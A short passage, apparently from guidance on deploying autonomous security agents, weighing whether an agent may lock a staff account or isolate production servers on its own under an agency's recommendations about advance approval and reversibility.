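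Locking one staff account could meet the first condition, but it clearly changes the account's state. The two recommendations are compatible if advance approval for that type of action is enough, but the agency doesn't say whether it is. A manager who assumes it is should record why before the agent goes live. Letting an agent isolate production servers on its own would be much harder to defend, because the business may need a day to recover even if reconnecting the servers takes minutes.
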